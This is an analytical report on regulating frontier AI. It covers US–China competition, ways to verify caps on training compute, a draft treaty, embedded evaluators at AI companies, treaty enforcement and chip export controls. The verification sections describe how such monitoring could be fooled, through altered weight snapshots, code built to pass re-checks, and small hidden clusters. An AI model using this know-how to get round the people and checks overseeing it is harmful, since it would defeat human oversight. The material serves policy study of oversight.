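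China is close behind America, by three to seven months on the estimates given earlier. There is much less evidence that the rules under discussion would make America lose that lead. SB 53 has applied to the leading American developers since January 2026, and their models have improved faster since then than before. The law may have slowed them slightly, but not noticeably. Chinese companies must follow rules too, such as registering chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips.

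The argument is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone, which could well let China pull ahead, but it is weak against audits or incident reports. Many Americans are also unpersuaded. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development.

### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

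Regulation can help large companies, even when they opposed it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, and found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology providers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15 percent. Websites mostly dropped smaller providers, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

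Anthropic's defenders can reply that SB 53, which the company endorsed, largely spares small developers, and that the limits Amodei proposes would bind Anthropic too. A company trying to burden start-ups would more likely ask the government to require a licence of every developer. Altman came closer to this in May 2023, when he suggested to the Senate that the government license the most capable models, although he wanted to exempt smaller companies.

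The reply is weaker for future competitors. A start-up that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic would face the same rules without Anthropic's experience of complying with them, and a cap on capabilities could help today's leading companies keep their lead. But a rule can serve a company's interests and still be good. DuPont probably expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. A rule is better judged by whether it reduces the danger and whether a newcomer could afford to comply.

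## Could a limit on AI development be checked?

Governments could probably check a limit on the largest AI training runs, because those runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. They would find it much harder to check a limit low enough to stop progress, or one that covered research and the everyday running of models. Many of the devices that could show what a chip is doing are still unbuilt or untested.

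### Why inspectors would count chips

An agreement would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterward is too late to prevent a dangerous model from existing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats training compute as a proxy for danger. The proxy is crude, but inspectors can count chips and work out how much computing those chips could have done.

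Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. China is building its own supply chain, so production may not stay this concentrated.

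The number of chips a training run needs depends on its size and length. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. A run of *C* FLOP that lasts *T* seconds therefore needs *C*/(4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × *T*) chips. The table assumes the run takes 100 days and each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The last column is based on rough judgements by Scher and colleagues, who think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000.

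| Size of run | H100s needed | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Probably |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Perhaps |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Doubtful |

A training run at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes. The hardware for a run one-hundredth of that size could fit in part of an ordinary office building, so a cap set that low would be much harder to check.

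### What each method would show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country isn't doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared, but no single method does both well.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Exists now? | Secrets at risk |
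|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from the declared stock | Chips that nobody registered | Only in parts, such as sales and export records | Who owns how many chips |
| Location checks | Chips moved to another region | What the chips compute | Early versions | Rough location |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites | Small sites, and what any site is for | Yes | Little that is new |
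| Inspections | Extra or missing chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Not under any AI treaty | Site layout, and possibly model weights |
| Re-checked training records | Runs that differ from what the developer declared | Runs on chips outside the scheme | As research | Data and code |
| Devices on chips or networks | Undeclared work at a known site | Sites without the devices | Some components | Potentially anything the chips process |
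| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | A small, loyal team | Yes, in some countries | Whatever staff disclose |

### Finding the chips

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. New chips would be fairly easy to register because few plants make them. Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to register, and the location of some is already unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. If those were H100s, even 10,000 would be enough for about 35 secret clusters that could each complete a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in 100 days.

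A location check can reveal that a registered chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres away. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed requiring exported AI chips to carry a location check, and in December Nvidia announced optional software of this kind. But a chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or hidden, and someone would have to go and look to find out which. Importing countries may also distrust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied installing any.

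Satellites can photograph a large data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, and grid operators know how much electricity it uses. Epoch AI already tracks large sites this way, along with public permits. These methods intrude very little, but they can't show whether a data centre trains models or serves customers.

On-site inspectors could compare the chips with the register, seal the ones that are switched off and install cameras. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites and has sealed over 23,000 items, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. In the United States, the nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Counting chips needn't reveal anything stored on them, but the risk of revealing data is greater when inspectors need to know what the chips have been used for.

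### Checking what the chips did

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to check a training run without watching all of it. ("Chinchilla" is the name of a language model.) It works roughly as follows:

1. Software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in their memory.
2. The developer keeps records of the run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
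3. Inspectors choose some snapshots at random, and the developer has to show which run produced each one.
4. Inspectors repeat a short stretch of that run and check that they get nearly the same weights.

Random sampling makes this practical. If an operator spends a share *f* of its chips' time on a secret run, inspectors who check *n* random snapshots have a 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of finding at least one from that run. For a 95 percent chance, they need 29 snapshots if the run takes up a tenth of the chips' time, and 299 if it takes up one percent.

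The calculation assumes that operators can't alter the snapshots or invent a convincing false history for them. Nobody has shown that a determined government couldn't do either. Repeating a training run also seldom gives exactly the same results, because chips may add numbers in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open problem.

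To protect trade secrets, inspectors could re-run the computations on a small computer cluster that both sides have examined and locked. The cluster would take in the developer's data and output only whether the developer had complied. Both sides would have to trust the cluster, and Baker and colleagues list building one as work still to be done.

Researchers have described three technical layers of verification. Security features inside the chips could record what each chip does, which would reveal more than the other two layers. But a government might suspect that a foreign manufacturer had tampered with these features, and chips without good enough security might need replacing. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and analysts would check whether it fits the declared work. The third layer would use sensors, such as power meters, to estimate a site's total computing.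 Technicians could add at least some versions of the taps and sensors to existing data centres.

Sensor-based estimates of total compute have to be very accurate if the cap is low. A site with 10,000 H100s can do about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a month at 40 percent use, so a 10 percent error in the estimate could hide a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the cap were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same site would need almost ten months of undeclared work to reach it, and a 10 percent error would matter much less.

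A simpler check is for inspectors to allow only slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a site with slow cables could serve customers but would struggle to train a large model. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the work itself, but new training methods that need less communication would weaken the check.

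### Relying on people

Baker and colleagues' other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These layers need the least preparation and can reveal what satellites miss, as the defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

These methods work less well when fewer people know about a violation and when those people are more loyal. If each of 500 staff had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, at least one would almost certainly report it. With 20 staff, the chance would be only 18 percent. A government could also choose people it trusts and threaten their families. AI may make violations harder to detect, since a team that relies on AI agents for its programming and experiments needs fewer people.

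Several imperfect methods can be effective together. If two methods each miss 30 percent of violations, and miss them for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 9 percent. But the reasons may well be related. A secret site full of unregistered chips would escape the registry, the inspectors and the network taps, leaving mostly intelligence services and informers to find it.

### A draft treaty

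Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
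|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

A developer seeking approval would have to show the coalition all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree before training started, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models. The coalition could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

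These limits are far stricter than anything in current law. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act, and it would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and better methods would keep making models of the same size more capable.

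Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register such clusters and would then update the register every 90 days. They would also monitor chip factories and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If inspectors couldn't determine what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

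The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. A coalition office would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit, and governments would have to prevent people from publishing, teaching or funding the prohibited work. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it.

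Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that governments could abuse its surveillance powers. They concede that no government is ready to sign it and suggest starting with transparency measures. An agreement with a higher cap would be easier to check, though they would consider it too dangerous. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a related system in which chips report their computing to a national body and an international agency, and the agency can lower the limit as algorithms improve.

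### What 16 chips can do

The limit on unregistered clusters is meant to make a prohibited run impractically slow. At 40 percent utilization, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, operations per second. At that rate, 10<sup>24</sup> operations take about 156 million seconds, or roughly five years.

Scher and colleagues' own figure is two years. They assume that the chips are busy half the time and that using less precise numbers doubles the chips' speed. Either way, few people would wait that long to build a model already behind the frontier. But the limit on further training of existing models is ten times lower, so the same 16 chips could exceed it in ten weeks to six months. A small group could break that rule without owning enough chips to register. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might have to lower the registration limit to eight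 chips, although small clusters are the hardest to find.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms would weaken the limit on small clusters as well as the cap itself. Scher and colleagues round the Epoch AI estimate given earlier to a threefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given ability. At that rate, the 16 chips soon become a problem:

| Years of progress | Compute to match a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
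|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 months |

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. The alternative is to lower the cap every year, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be wrong even if it were possible.

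The ban on research is probably the hardest part of the draft to check. Scher and colleagues point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also look for unapproved methods in the training runs they monitor. But developing a new idea may take only a few small experiments, which satellites and power meters couldn't detect. The ban might still slow research considerably, since scientists make less progress when they can't publish or recruit openly.

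### When running a model matters as much as training it

Models also improve without more training. Many give better answers when they compute for longer before replying, and companies use existing models to help build new ones. A cap on training doesn't cover either of these uses. Controlling how people run models would require inspectors to know what the models are working on, which could expose customers' data and company secrets.

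Scher and colleagues' draft assumes that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, but that assumption is now out of date. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in model improvement at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A treaty that capped only new training would still let developers use existing models to search for better algorithms. If a treaty also banned that research, inspectors would have to look for it among millions of ordinary tasks.

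Lifland notes that the AI Futures Project would instead cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development. This addresses the danger more directly than a cap on single training runs. But the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments, so someone would have to check how a company classifies its work. An inspector inside the company could do that better than a satellite or a count of chips.

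### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would check a company's safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this because it wants to do such work itself, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

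Anthropic's first such team comes from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly like the company's own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

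METR published its first findings under this arrangement on 5 November. The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

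Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because that evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and arms inspectors also keep secrets. A rival company or government might accept METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence, but only if it trusted METR.

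Even with this access, METR could not measure progress precisely. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate rests largely on benchmark scores, and other reasonable ways of analysing them gave results between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. If an agreement had allowed no more than 1.5 times that rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. Compliance with a cap on compute or a fixed waiting period would be easier to judge than compliance with a limit on how fast models improve.

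### Can a company choose its own inspectors?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Unlike METR, American bank examiners have the legal power to demand records and order changes, and a bank can't make them leave. Even so, they sometimes fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. They had seen many of the problems but didn't make the bank fix them in time.

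*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The staffing point is fair. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, and included around fifteen interviews at a company with thousands of employees. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. But it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the company's models, and it has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

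Gyges is most convincing about METR's lack of authority. If METR reported that Anthropic was breaking a promise, it could not make the company stop, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Ending it would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but probably not enough if billions of dollars depended on the result.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI was free to offer less because no law defines what an evaluator must be able to see.

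A law requiring employee-like access, as Amodei proposes, would stop companies from turning evaluators away, but companies should not be able to choose their evaluators either. A regulator could license evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. The evaluators would also need excellent security, since anyone who wants a company's secrets could try to steal them from its evaluators. METR (2026) reported two near-misses this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers tried to reach internal data but failed.

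Embedded evaluators would help the United States enforce its own rules, but they would do little to reassure China, which has no reason to trust an American nonprofit. American companies would likewise be reluctant to give laptops to Chinese inspectors. Rival governments are more likely to accept chip counts and locked computers that report only a verdict.

### How long would a working system take to build?

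| Part of the system | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Locate the largest data centres | Days or weeks |
| Register clusters above 16 H100s | 120 days, the deadline in the draft treaty |
| Develop less secure on-chip monitoring | Months |
| Develop monitoring that can resist a capable government | 2 to 5 years |
| Add it to existing chips | 1 to 2 years more, if governments already track the chips |
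| Replace old chips with secure ones | About 4 years more |

These figures come from Scher and colleagues, who take the development times from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security. They saw little progress in the year after that report, so they count the two to five years from late 2025. The 120 days is a deadline rather than a forecast, and looks optimistic for small clusters. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, though some would take years of preparation.

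Governments could begin before the complete system is ready by capping only the largest training runs. They could check the cap with a registry, satellites, resident inspectors and rewards for whistleblowers. These methods would miss small violations, but any run that exceeded a high cap would have to be large.

Delay makes a limit harder to check, though. Today a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If the compute needed to reach the same ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, training a model with that ability in 100 days will take about 3,200 H100s in two years and about 120 in five. By the time the most secure monitoring is ready, a cap meant to stop developers from reaching that ability might have to cover clusters too small to find reliably.

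## What happens to a state that breaks or leaves an agreement?

A state that breaks or leaves an agreement often faces few consequences, unless other states can easily punish it or it loses a benefit it wants to keep. No court can force a state to comply, and most treaties let their members leave. Trade agreements have the best record, probably because members can withhold the benefits from only the member that cheats. In AI, the most obvious benefit to withhold is access to advanced chips. The United States already restricts China's access, but it does so to hold China back rather than to reward restraint.

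### Why states are hard to punish

Officials can seize the assets of a company that ignores a fine, but nobody has that power over a state. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and it cannot enforce its rulings. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

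*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot punish them, and that the Council deadlocked over Syria's chemical weapons. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so it could not punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement.

Punishment is therefore up to other states. A penalty deters cheating if its cost, multiplied by the chance that others detect the cheating and the chance that they then impose the penalty, exceeds the gain. If cheating is worth 40, the penalty costs 100 and others detect 80 percent of violations, they must be at least 50 percent likely to act on what they find. Each kind of penalty is credible under different conditions:

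| Penalty | Example | Credible if |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of reputation | Other states doubt the cheat's next promise | The cheat needs their cooperation later |
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Iran exceeded nuclear limits after the United States left their deal | The others would rather drop the limit than keep it alone |
| Loss of benefits | Expulsion from a treaty body | Members can exclude one state and keep the benefits themselves |
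| Trade penalties | The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders | Members lose little by imposing them |
| Denial of technology | American controls on AI chips | There are few suppliers, and they cooperate |
| Force | Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites | The attacker can find the target and withstand retaliation |

Threatening to withdraw if another state cheats is awkward in AI. If China cheated and the United States resumed training in response, China would lose the advantage it had gained, but the danger that led both to accept a limit would return. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that reputation would be the great powers' main reason to comply. But reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, and a state that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage might not care about its reputation.

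### Leaving legally

A state can often avoid a violation by leaving first. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it may leave on the treaty's terms, or at any time if every other party agrees. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave without that agreement only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks that the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI might meet these conditions.

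Exit clauses usually require notice. For a cap on training compute, Finke recommends four months, so that members could respond if an outsider started building a frontier data centre. The fastest one so far took roughly that long to build. Most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. A departing state would still have to obey the cap during those four months, but could use them to prepare to exceed it.

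Letting states leave an agreement easily weakens its limits, but forbidding them to leave could weaken those limits more. Governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and Finke argues that a state with too little freedom is more likely to cheat. Finke therefore proposes an agreement with a fixed term, which states could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances. During that term, a new organisation would work out when developers could safely use more compute.

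### Do treaties work without penalties?

The broadest attempt to answer this is the 2022 paper *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Of these, 82 reported their results well enough to be combined statistically. The research covered 53 treaties, according to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview about it.

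*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, finds that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their parties intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect overall. In these areas, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. This is discouraging for AI, where most agreements so far rely on disclosure.

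Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement mechanisms, probably in part because countries can retaliate against a single country that breaks the rules by raising tariffs on its goods. They cannot exclude just that country from the benefits of a stable climate or a lower risk of AI catastrophe.

Combining results from such different treaties loses information, however. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect differs from zero rather than how large or important it is. A study with four times as much data will typically give twice the Z-statistic for the same effect. An average for all environmental treaties can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously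 enough to detect a benefit.

A treaty's effect is also hard to separate from states' reasons for joining it. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and then faced few consequences for ignoring it. The finding on enforcement could have a similar flaw, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. But *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still change what they do. The evidence favours including penalties in an AI agreement, but doesn't show how much they would help.

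### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) shows how a penalty could keep countries in a demanding agreement. Without one, the only stable coalitions in its basic model have two or three countries, much as in Barrett's. If ten identical countries acted alone, each would set a carbon price at a tenth of the ideal level, and forming pairs would raise it to a fifth.

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because it is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining. Nordhaus calculates that a low tariff would attract most countries if the carbon price is at most $50 a ton. Peterson's *Climate Club*, a proposal based on this work, puts the tariff at 4 percent.

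A made-up example shows why a low tariff stops working at higher carbon prices. Suppose a country outside the club sells it $100 billion of goods a year, so a 4 percent tariff costs the country up to $4 billion a year. At a carbon price of $50 a ton, joining would mean cutting 75 million tons of emissions a year. If the cost of cutting each ton rises steadily from almost nothing to $50, the average is $25 and the total is about $1.9 billion, so the country joins. At $100 a ton, it would have to cut twice as much at twice the average cost, for a total of $7.5 billion, so it would rather pay the tariff.

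Later models support the idea but not always the low tariff. The best club in Bourany (2024) needs a 50 percent tariff on non-members, which would also raise prices for members and invite retaliation. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour 2025) estimates that a club could achieve 33 to 68 percent of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would, compared with 3.4 percent for carbon border taxes that don't serve as a threat. The EU has had a carbon border tax since January 2026, but no group of governments has yet tested a club with penalty tariffs. The G7 launched a "Climate Club" in 2022 without them.

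### North Korea and Iran

Inspectors caught North Korea and Iran hiding nuclear work, but other states struggled to do anything about it. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) describes both countries as highly resistant to international efforts and willing to bear considerable financial costs.

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. It left in 2003, claiming it owed only the one remaining day of notice. The United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

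North Korea has been under UN sanctions ever since, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. An attack on North Korea would have put Seoul at risk, because the city is within range of North Korean artillery. The sanctions have also lost support. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them.

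Iran stayed in the treaty. After years of sanctions, it agreed in 2015 to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. On 12 June, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later.

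The bombing damaged Iran's nuclear sites but left outsiders knowing less about the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for the enriched uranium. A much larger war followed in 2026 and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal let any participant restore UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An AI agreement could copy the clause, but it would also need to protect states from losing the promised benefits while they are still complying, as Iran did. China, for example, would have reason to ask whether the next American president would keep a promise to supply chips.

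### Chip controls as a limit without consent

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These export controls are a binding limit on AI development, but China never agreed to them and they don't restrain American developers. Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne.

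Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department tried to close this route in a rule that it released on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies.
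- They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high, unless the buyer is an American company.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

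Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 needed. A Chinese company could still rent enough compute at one site to train a respectable model, but not a frontier model.

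Enforcement has been uneven. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader rule from the Biden administration, then took 18 months to replace it. Meanwhile, restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible smuggling, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it follows American rules.

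China threatened countermeasures, saying the November rule violated the two leaders' understandings, but has held back so far. On 24 November it extended a pause on its own restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Each country can therefore hurt the other's chip industry, which may discourage both from escalating.

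### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese companies probably can't buy all the chips they need at home, but there seems to be no good estimate of the shortfall. If they could, they would be unlikely to rent chips abroad or pay smugglers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rentals and another 7 percent from smuggling.

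If the United States closed both routes completely and China found no replacement, China would lose about 40 percent of its expected compute. If that compute were growing 4.2 times a year, as frontier training compute has, the loss would set China back by about four months. The real delay would probably be shorter because some chips would still get through. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, so smuggled chips would be hard to spot.

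The best Chinese models are only three to seven months behind American ones, which suggests that the controls have not crippled Chinese developers. But the gap doesn't measure their effect. Without the controls, China might have caught up, or it might still be behind because American companies spend more. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to China's efforts to build its own chips. He thinks those chips are "probably many years behind", but he is defending his government's policy.

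### Could chips reward members of an agreement?

Chip supply looks like a good basis for a club in Nordhaus's sense, because a few suppliers could exclude outsiders. These include TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only states that accepted a limit and inspections could buy chips. A member that cheated would keep the chips it had but get no new ones. If the other members' stocks doubled every year, the cheating member would have half as many chips as a similar member after one year and a quarter as many after two.

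Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements. Three include export controls on AI chips, and one of these would also stop outsiders from renting chips in the cloud. A club of states that rewards members with access to chips would also need to control how members use them, because chips are the main input to the AI development that the agreement limits. The club could supply chips for running existing models and monitor them to prevent large training runs.

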